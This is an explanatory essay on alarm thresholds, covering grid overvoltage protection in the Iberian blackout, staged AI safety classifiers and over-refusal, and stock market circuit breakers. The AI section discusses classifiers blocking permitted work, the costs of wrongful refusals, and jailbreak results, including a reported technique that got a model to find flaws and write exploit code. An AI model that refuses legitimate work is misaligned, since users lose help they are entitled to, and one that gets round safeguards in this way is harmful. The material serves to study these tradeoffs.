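Spanish rules required generators to stay connected at voltages up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The panel found that many protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Power Magazine reports that some thresholds were set below the required level and that some equipment disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The trade publication Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, counts at least nine incorrect disconnections.

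The Granada transformer's protection measured the voltage on its 220 kV side, so it disconnected the transformer while the 400 kV grid was well within limits. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) explains that fast changes on the 400 kV side can cause an overvoltage on the 220 kV side. A single trigger like this can disconnect several plants that could have tolerated the voltage.

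The evidence from Badajoz is less clear. The 435.4 kV reading was slightly above the limit, but the loss of the first plants may already have affected it. Bialek, writing after the final report, attributes the Badajoz disconnections to overvoltage and says the grid was below 435 kV until 12:33:18. The panel could not establish the cause of most disconnections in the third group.

Grid operators plan for the loss of any one large piece of equipment, but by Red Eléctrica's count at least nine disconnected incorrectly within about 20 seconds. A threshold set too low has no effect until the voltage reaches it, so the same rise in voltage exposed many bad settings at once. That many independent faults in so short a time would have been extraordinarily unlikely.

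Even correct settings would have left very little room for error. Spain allowed normal operation up to 435 kV, the same voltage at which plants were permitted to disconnect, so a plant set to exactly that level might have had no margin. Most of Europe, including Portugal, limits normal operation to 420 kV. Portugal also uses its wind and solar plants to control voltage. No generators disconnected there until the collapse in Spain raised the voltage.

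Another trigger, automatic load shedding, made matters worse. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, on the assumption that there is too little generation. It worked as designed in both countries, but the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage again. Bialek notes that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. The protection on the lines to France disconnected them when Spain fell out of step, which kept the disturbance from spreading across Europe.

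The panel's simulations show that the grid would have survived if more equipment had been ready to control the voltage by absorbing reactive power. It is less certain that correct thresholds alone would have been enough, because the voltage was already rising before the Granada transformer disconnected. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, blames incorrect disconnections and conventional plants that absorbed too little reactive power. EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, emphasises long-standing weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage. The panel found evidence for both explanations. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies.

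### What the panel recommended

The panel recommended that grid operators check the thresholds and time delays of overvoltage protection, including the protection on shared transformers. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that a shared transformer should tolerate as much overvoltage as the most tolerant plant behind it, which would stop one cautious setting from overriding several better ones.

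Raising every threshold would expose equipment to damage, so the panel also wanted to keep the voltage further from the thresholds. It recommended that Spain adopt the 420 kV limit, switch reactors automatically and have generators respond to the voltage instead of absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. It also recommended that small rooftop solar systems, many of which had disconnected without the operators' knowledge, be able to stay connected through brief overvoltages, and that emergency plans cover rapid changes in voltage as well as falling frequency. The recommendations are voluntary, but Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025 and has since adopted further rules.

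The panel also wanted grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, since even a harmless one can reveal a bad setting. One such warning came shortly after 11:00 on the day of the blackout. The voltage rose by about 30 kV in some places, and transformers supplying the railway disconnected at two substations near Zaragoza, although the grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) suggests that the transformers' owner had not adjusted them quickly enough, and describes the event as a prelude to what may have happened elsewhere an hour and a half later.

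## Screening in stages: content blocking by AI systems

Some AI companies use a form of two-of-two voting to screen what people ask their models to do. A program that needs little computing power checks every exchange (a user's request and the model's answer) and passes the suspicious ones to a better program that needs more. Only the second program can block the answer.

### False alarms and misses at the first check

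Suppose that 100 exchanges in every million are dangerous. The first check flags 98% of the dangerous exchanges and 5% of the safe ones. The second blocks 95% of the dangerous exchanges that reach it and 1% of the safe ones. Then the expected counts are these:

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 |
| Reach the second check | 98 | 49,995 |
| End in a block | 93 | 500 |

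The first check flags about 500 safe exchanges for every dangerous one, which would be intolerable if each flag blocked an answer. But of the 49,995 people wrongly flagged, only 500 lose an answer. For the other 49,495, the false alarm uses a little computing and may cause a short delay. C0 in the cost formula is therefore tiny at the first check, so the best threshold for that check is low.

Staging also saves computing. If the first check uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, and the second uses 20 but runs on only 5% of exchanges, the two stages use an average of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per exchange, compared with 20 for running the second check on everything.

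Misses at the first check are another matter. Two dangerous exchanges never reach the second check, and even a perfect second check could not block them. The overall hit rate is the product of the two hit rates, here 0.98 × 0.95 = 93%, so it can never exceed that of the first stage. (A company may find some misses later by looking through records for patterns of misuse, but by then the user has the answer.)

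The first check therefore has to use little compute and still be reasonably accurate. The detector in the running example would have to flag half of all safe exchanges to catch 98% of dangerous ones, and the compute needed would rise from 2 units to 11.

The example also assumes that the second check wrongly blocks only 1% of the safe exchanges that reach it. The first check has already wrongly flagged these exchanges, and the second may well make the same mistake with some of them, such as a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose. Staging prevents more false alarms if the two checks rely on different evidence.

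### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built an early version of its screen without stages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the answer as the model produces it. Either could block the exchange on its own, as in one-of-two voting. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

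The screen was mainly meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public contest to break the screen found one universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden questions.

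Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the staged version in January 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request. This more than halved the rate of successful attacks but took 50% more computing. They then put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it, and later replaced that first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activations. Claude produces these activations anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computing.

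If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a small Claude model. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Unlike a vote, the average reflects how high the probe's score was, so a very high score is harder to overrule than a borderline one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why the probe and classifier together caught more attacks than either alone.

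The probe scores an answer continuously as Claude writes it, so a long safe answer gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. The probe averages its recent scores so that a single odd word is unlikely to trigger one.

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
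|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a cheap classifier first | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Adding a lightweight first stage cut computing by four-fifths but hardly changed the refusal rate. Anthropic contrasts the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in this comparison. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than staging, perhaps from retuning the older design or measuring it differently. The saving in computing is much clearer. The final design uses 3.5% as much computing as the older one, which lowers the overhead from 23.7% to about 1%.

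In the final design, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The system refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those the probe passed on.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final design over about 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but one success is too few to measure a rate. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is above the figure for every other design in the table. A separate test gives better evidence that the probe helps. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and a small classifier together let fewer attacks through than two classifiers did.

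### What the refusal rates count

Anthropic describes both the 0.38% and the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. But Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused. That includes correct blocks, so it does not show how often the system would have been wrong. They measured it in shadow mode, counting the answers the system would have blocked in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two figures are also not quite comparable because the 0.38% was an increase over the model's own refusals.

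A hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day would block 380,000 of them at a rate of 0.38% and 50,000 at 0.05%. At the newer rate, the first stage would also flag 5.5 million exchanges, nearly all of which would continue without the user noticing the flag.

The number of wrongful blocks depends on the base rate. If one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous and the system catches 90% of those, 9,000 of the 50,000 blocks are correct and 41,000 are wrongful. If only one in 100,000 is dangerous, 49,100 are wrongful. The false-alarm rate is close to 0.05% in both cases, so Anthropic's loose wording has little effect on that figure. The wording matters more for judging whether a particular block was justified, because either 82% or 98% of blocks could be wrongful.

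A rate per exchange also doesn't show how much each block matters. Someone who asks for help with a novel can rephrase the request, but someone who asks about worrying symptoms may put off seeing a doctor, and an engineer who can't get help with a security flaw may leave it open for longer. A researcher may have to abandon a line of work. If the company closes an account because of repeated false alarms, the user can no longer use it for anything else either. The blocks are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If all 50,000 fell on a million exchanges about toxicology and virology, people working in those fields would lose one answer in 20.

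### Testing models with harmless requests

Researchers also measure wrongful refusals by giving models harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (2023), an early benchmark by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its standard instructions.

Newer models refuse harmless requests much less often, but the improvement is not uniform. Anthropic reports in Claude Opus 5's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, that its rate of refusing harmless requests is among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic also reports that in tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for refusal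 would have the same effect, so the result does not show whether Sonnet 5 is better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones.

A benchmark of 250 prompts is too small to check a rate like 0.05%. A model that refused none of them could still have a true refusal rate of 1.2% on such prompts. The prompts are also deliberately confusing, so the refusal rate on them is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary traffic.

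Tests of the model alone can also miss most of the false alarms, because a separate classifier may block a request that the model would have answered. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, very rarely refused harmless prompts on topics such as users' wellbeing and political bias. But the model's classifiers initially blocked almost every question about biology.

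### Safety margins in cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of trusted organisations as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. It set Fable 5's thresholds to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and describes it as much larger than for any earlier model.

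In cybersecurity, many requests are dual use, meaning that they could help either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
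| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of the safety margin lies in the third category. Blocking those requests is deliberate, but Anthropic says most of them are harmless, so for the user most of these blocks are false alarms.

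The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes requests look slightly safer to the classifier, a low-risk request may get through, but a very dangerous one still scores above the threshold.

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June by imposing export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

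Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. In the cost formula, e was close to zero for these requests because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Blocking them therefore prevented little direct harm, so the extra false alarms are hard to justify on that ground. The better argument for blocking them is that a trick that works on low-risk requests today might later be extended to dangerous ones.

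In biology the thresholds were stricter still. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because of the danger from dual-use requests. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In testing, this cut biology blocks by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. So most of the requests blocked earlier were ones Anthropic was willing to allow two months later, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

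The reductions continued in the autumn. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early tests of Fable 5.2, which followed in November, recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of the blocks with Fable 5.1 were in cybersecurity.

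These figures count all blocks, so they do not give a wrongful-block rate. A fall in blocks could also mean that more harmful requests are getting through. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the company has not simply raised its thresholds.

The closest figure to an overall block rate comes from the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no blocks in more than 95% of sessions, so up to 5% could have had one. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a narrower set of dangers. But even if every session had 20 exchanges, a rate of 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per exchange, roughly five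 times their rate.

### Whether so many false alarms are justified

Anthropic justifies the biology threshold by arguing that misuse of a model as capable as Fable 5 could be catastrophic. The company's tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere. Sophisticated attackers can also disguise their work as ordinary research, so trusting a request because it looks legitimate is risky.

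Even a very small chance of catastrophe can justify many minor inconveniences, as an example with invented numbers shows. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, and one in 10 billion blocked requests would otherwise have led to such an attack, blocking saves an average of one life per million blocked requests. If each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, a million of them waste about 19 years, which is less than most people would lose by dying in an attack.

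But wrongful blocks can do worse than waste time. If one block in a million delayed medical care long enough to kill someone, those deaths would cancel the whole benefit. And if only one blocked request in a trillion would have led to an attack, blocking 100 million requests would save one life and waste about 1,900 years of people's time. No one has measured any of these probabilities. The size of the feared catastrophe is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it isn't enough to determine the threshold.

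Anthropic also argues that the alternative to a very broad classifier was delaying the model by weeks or months. For people who use the model to write software or analyse data, even a heavily restricted version is better than no release. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with a crude biology classifier, but it does not show that the later, narrower safety margin is the right size, because by then nobody was proposing to withdraw the model.

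pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over how a new Anthropic model handled questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery. The company acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. In October, it conceded in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

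Interconnects was more forgiving about the biology and cybersecurity filters. It described them as frustrating and apparently quite sensitive, but said Anthropic was entitled to use them and consistent in doing so. It objected more strongly to less visible safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. Visibility matters for tuning as well as fairness, because users can report a false alarm only if they know the trigger went off.

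### Weaker models and partial answers

When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model instead of simply refusing. Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. The user usually still gets an answer, but an attacker can't use the abilities that only the stronger model has.

Passing a flagged request to Opus 5 instead of refusing it reduces the harm of the response, as a gentler airbag does, so a lower threshold becomes reasonable. Someone who wants a blood test explained may get nearly as good an answer from Opus 5 as from Fable, so C0 is close to zero. A chemist designing a drug may lose almost as much as from a refusal. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still passed requests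 about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

Another mild response is to answer only part of a question. Since 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has trained its models to give what it calls safe completions, which answer as much of a sensitive question as is safe. For example, a model could explain how a vaccine works but leave out the laboratory procedure. This is enough for a student but not for a vaccine developer, whose work may require the same details an attacker wants.

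### Verified access

An attacker and a defender sometimes type the same words. Anthropic says the difference in high-risk cybersecurity is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot reliably determine this, however well its developers train it. Checking the user's identity provides new evidence, as a smoke detector does when a welding torch has falsely triggered the flame detectors.

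Verification changes the threshold by changing the base rate. In the running example, suppose danger is present in one case in 1,000 among verified users instead of one in 100. If the harms of misses and false alarms stay the same, the best score threshold rises from 2.32 to 3.48, and the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.025%. The trigger also catches only 7% of dangers instead of 37%. This is acceptable while verified users are as trustworthy as they seem, but the trigger would rarely stop someone who steals a verified account. Professionals also lose more from a wrongful block, which is another reason to give them a higher threshold.

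Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three levels of access since October 2026, each with fewer blocks than the public models. A similar programme covers the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in both fields to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 without the strong safeguards. Pogorelec reports that companies with a Claude Enterprise subscription can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme, but only through a tool that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. This limits what people can do with the model instead of who can use it.

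OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.5, an earlier model, which it offered at three levels of access. The default version helped users review and repair code. Verified defenders could also use it to analyse malicious software and confirm that a suspected flaw was real. A specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, allowed authorised penetration testing and required stronger verification and account controls. OpenAI says the scheme is meant to help defenders while still restricting requests that could cause real harm.

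OpenAI's newer programme, Daybreak, lets approved users of its coding app turn on "reduced refusals" for a particular request. If they turn it on only when they need it, the ordinary safeguards still cover the rest of their work, which limits the damage if someone else gains access to the account. When reviewing applications, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large security company can show that ability more easily than a student or independent researcher, who may be just as honest but has to keep using the version with more false alarms.

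## When people react to the threshold: market halts, ignored warnings and adversaries

The cost formula assumes that the base rate, the scores of safe and dangerous cases, and e, the fraction of harm that the response averts, stay the same wherever the threshold is set. But they can change when people react to the threshold, as someone does by stealing a verified account to face a higher one. Traders who expect a halt may sell early, which changes the scores. People who have heard too many false warnings may stop obeying them, which reduces e. A thief who knows the alarm level can steal less, or nothing, so both the base rate and the scores of dangerous cases depend on the threshold.

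### Why an expected halt makes investors sell

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index falls by a set percentage. American exchanges introduced one in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. Regulators hoped that a pause would let investors gather information instead of selling in a panic. But a halt also harms people who have good reasons to trade, because it stops them from trading.

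Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, present a model in which expecting a halt does harm even though nobody panics. In an example from a draft of the same title by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), investors trade because they disagree about what shares are worth. The optimists, whose beliefs are correct, own 90% of the wealth, and the pessimists think shares are worth 2% less. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth, so the pessimists lower it by only about 0.2%.

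In the example, the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls 5%. An investor who holds shares bought with borrowed money when the market closes can't sell if bad news arrives, and could lose everything. The optimists therefore have to repay their loans before it closes. The pessimists then have to put all their wealth into shares, which they will do only at a price they consider fair. So at the threshold, the price has to fall to the pessimists' valuation, although they own only a small part of the wealth.

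The optimists anticipate this and cut back their holdings before the price reaches the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price both by reducing what the shares are worth and by making a closure more likely. This raises volatility, the typical size of price movements. In the example, daily volatility never exceeds about 3.2% without a halt. With a halt, it reaches 6% at the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, but only 4.5% three-quarters of the way through, because a later closure locks investors in for less time. For the same reason, a 15-minute halt should have a much weaker effect than the closure in the model.

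Higher volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold, which is the magnet effect. A rough estimate of its size treats the price as a random walk that starts one percentage point above the threshold, in a 390-minute trading day. With daily volatility of 3.2%, the price has a 26% chance of reaching the threshold within half an hour. With volatility of 6%, the chance is 55%. This comparison overstates the effect, because volatility in the model reaches 6% only at the threshold. When the price is only a tenth of a point away, the chances are 91% and 95%, so the halt makes little difference because the price is very likely to reach the threshold anyway.

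Anyone who sets a threshold using records from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the rule will halt trading. Chen and colleagues warn that this can lead regulators to set the threshold too close to normal prices. A silent trial would produce the same underestimate, because investors would have no halt to fear.

The result depends on borrowing. If the optimists can afford to own the whole stock market without loans, they don't have to sell before a closure, and a halt can even raise prices and reduce volatility. The 2017 draft describes this case as unlikely in the United States because safe bonds are scarce compared with shares. Assuming half the value of corporate bonds is safe, it estimates that safe bonds were worth about 17% as much as shares in 2016, and still less than shares when government debt is included.

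A halt can also do good in the model. In a version where the disagreement between investors changes with the news, a halt makes a gap of more than 6% between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely, though a gap of 4.5% to 6% becomes more likely. With fewer extreme falls, lenders force fewer investors to sell. Chen and colleagues conclude in the published article that whether investors are better off overall depends on why they trade. A halt blocks useful trades if investors trade mainly to pass risks to people better able to bear them, but it limits their losses if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs. A regulator cannot tell from prices alone why investors are trading, so the costs in the formula are uncertain as well as the probabilities.

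The model's developers tested it on records of individual trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini futures, contracts that closely follow the S&P 500 share index. They measured how far the market was from the nearest halt threshold at each moment. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility rose as this distance shrank, and rose faster close to the threshold. Trading volume also increased, and large downward movements became more common relative to upward ones.

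All of this fits the model, but volatility usually rises when prices fall sharply, whether or not a halt is near. The market also rarely came close to a halt. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which American exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, the S&P 500 had fallen by at least 6% on only five days since the exchanges last overhauled their safeguards. All five were between 9 and 18 March 2020, so the evidence from nearest the threshold comes mostly from a few days of one crisis.

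### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after steep falls in share prices the year before. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold, then reached 7% seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the session was over in half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

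This pattern is consistent with the magnet effect. Investors who had just been through one halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell quickly. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility. But with only two days to study and no comparison, we can't tell how far prices would have fallen if trading had continued. Some of the selling after each 15-minute halt may have come from people who would have sold anyway and had to wait.

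The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997. Its thresholds were then set in points on the Dow Jones index, so they had become stricter as the index rose. In 1988 the first threshold, 250 points, was a fall of 12%. Exchanges had raised it to 350 points by 1997, but that was a fall of only 4.54% when the index reached it at 2:36 pm. Trading stopped until 3:06, and by 3:30 the index had fallen to the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Afterwards, many people in the industry thought that the threat of closure and the small gap between the thresholds had added to the selling. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, found little sign that buyers had disappeared, which would have justified a halt, so in the terms used here the halt was a false alarm.

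The exchanges then moved the thresholds to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the index dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges lowered the thresholds to the present falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The Working Group describes this history as a pendulum. The exchanges were reacting each time to the latest error, which is a poor way to balance false alarms against misses when years pass between events.

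In Vereckey's article, Chen recommends setting the threshold in proportion to a market's normal volatility. If a market follows a random walk with a daily volatility of 3%, at some point in the day it falls 5% below its starting price on about one day in ten, 7% on about one day in 50 and 10% on about one day in 1,200. A 5% threshold would therefore halt trading about every two weeks, even without a magnet effect. In a market with a daily volatility of 1%, the same threshold would almost never halt trading on a normal day.

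### The American halts of March 2020

The 7% threshold stopped American trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The table gives the Working Group's figures, with falls measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall during the day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | 9.6% | 9.5% |
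| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The Working Group concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm, and that the evidence does not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It notes that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%. After each halt the index fell further but never reached 13%, so prices seemed to settle at levels unrelated to the thresholds.

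This argument is weaker than it looks, because a magnet effect makes reaching the threshold more likely but not certain, so a single day when prices stopped short of it proves little. A further fall after a halt also doesn't show that the threshold had no effect on trading beforehand. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, one of them after a single second. Futures prices had already fallen overnight by the maximum allowed, so stock traders had hardly any time to react to the approaching threshold.

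The halt on 18 March is more informative because prices had been falling for two hours beforehand. Just before it, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to its January level for most kinds of security, which is evidence against a rush to sell before the halt. Chen also saw no obvious signs that the market was failing as it approached the halts that month, so he thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

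Other studies are divided. The World Federation of Exchanges, which like the Working Group represents the organisations that run the halts, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in trading around the halts with changes elsewhere. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after markets reopened, but investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped on balance. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) quotes a source at a European exchange who thought that halts in single shares had worked well but that market-wide ones could add to uncertainty.

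Halts in single shares are far more common than market-wide ones, so most research is about them. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the results as inconsistent. Rules differ between exchanges, and many early studies used daily prices, which can't show what happens in the minutes before a halt. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found the opposite of a magnet effect in short interruptions. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices even reversed.

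*An experimental study of circuit breakers* suggests one reason for the disagreement. It compared nine artificial markets in a laboratory, some with temporary halts, some with closures and some with neither. People traded earlier when they faced a closure. This fits the Chinese and American cases, where the signs of a rush are clearest when the next threshold was only a few points away and would have ended trading for the day. A 15-minute pause at 7%, with the next threshold six points further down, gives investors much less to fear. The Working Group draws no conclusion about a magnet effect near the 20% fall that would close the American market, because the market has never fallen that far under the present rules.

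The model of Chen and colleagues leaves out an argument for halts. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, investors sell early because they fear others will sell first, much as depositors run on a bank. If nobody turns out to need the money, the selling was wasteful, and a halt that prevented it would have made everyone better off. But the regulator may be unable to tell such a run from a real need to sell, and no price threshold can separate them because both produce the same falling price.

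### Halting on volatility instead of price

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019; revised 2024) proposes stopping trading when volatility passes a threshold, whatever the price. Its model also produces a magnet effect when the trigger is a price, and the paper finds that a volatility trigger makes the side effects milder. It describes the proposal as a first step.

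There is a good case for basing halts on volatility rather than price. If prices fall 7% over six hours, in small steps and with plenty of buyers, the market is probably absorbing bad news as it should. A volatility trigger would let trading continue in that case, whereas a price trigger would stop it. Chen also thinks a rule based on price alone is probably a bad idea, and wants regulators to look for more direct signs of disorder.

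However, a volatility trigger doesn't remove the feedback. Traders who rush to sell because they expect a halt make prices jump, which raises the measured volatility that triggers the halt. Volatility can also be high for good reasons, such as important news. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) studies halts triggered by fast price movements immediately after the release of economic data. An efficient market may need to move quickly at such moments, so a trigger based on speed can halt trading that is orderly. The model by Lera and colleagues is a reason to test volatility triggers on a few markets first, but none has yet been through a market-wide crisis.

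Changing the response may be as useful as changing the score. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 1992 proposal to switch a troubled market to periodic auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a while and then carries them all out at a single price. Investors would have less reason to rush because they would know they could still sell at the next auction. Like a gentler airbag, this would reduce the harm of a false alarm, and it would also weaken the reaction to the threshold.

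### Warnings that people stop obeying

Unlike a market halt, which binds everyone, a warning works only if people act on it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss ratio to Aesop's fable. If six villagers leave their work for an hour, they lose $10 each, or $60 in total. A wolf would kill perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%. Up to nine cries in ten could then be false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

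Roulston and Smith then ask what the boy should do if he knows that false warnings make people less willing to come. Let c be the cost-loss ratio, w the probability of danger above which the forecaster issues a warning, and a the share of people who act on it. For simplicity, suppose that all forecast probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common and that they are accurate. The forecaster then issues a warning in a share 1 − w of cases, and the average chance of danger in those cases is (1 + w)/2. As a fraction of the loss L, the average saving per forecast is

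a(1 − w)[(1 + w)/2 − c].

If a doesn't depend on w, the saving is greatest when w = c, which is the usual rule. Now suppose that a equals w, so that everyone obeys a forecaster who warns only when certain and nobody obeys one who always warns. Lowering the threshold still adds some useful warnings, but it also makes people less likely to act on all the others. The best threshold becomes

w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)]/3.

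As c approaches zero, this approaches 1/√3, or 58%. A precaution that costs almost nothing would normally justify a warning at the slightest risk, but here the forecaster should wait until the danger is more likely than not. The table uses c = 0.1, as in the fable. Savings are net of the cost of precautions and are given as a share of what people would lose without any warnings.

| Warn when the probability of danger exceeds | Warnings that are false | People who obey | Saving if everyone obeyed | Actual saving |
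|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 81% | 8% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 77% | 23% |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | 57% | 34% |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 32% | 26% |

A forecaster who followed the cost-loss ratio would warn at a 10% probability and lose nine-tenths of the possible benefit. Warning at 59% would save four times as much as warning at 10%, but still less than half of what the 10% threshold would save if everyone obeyed.

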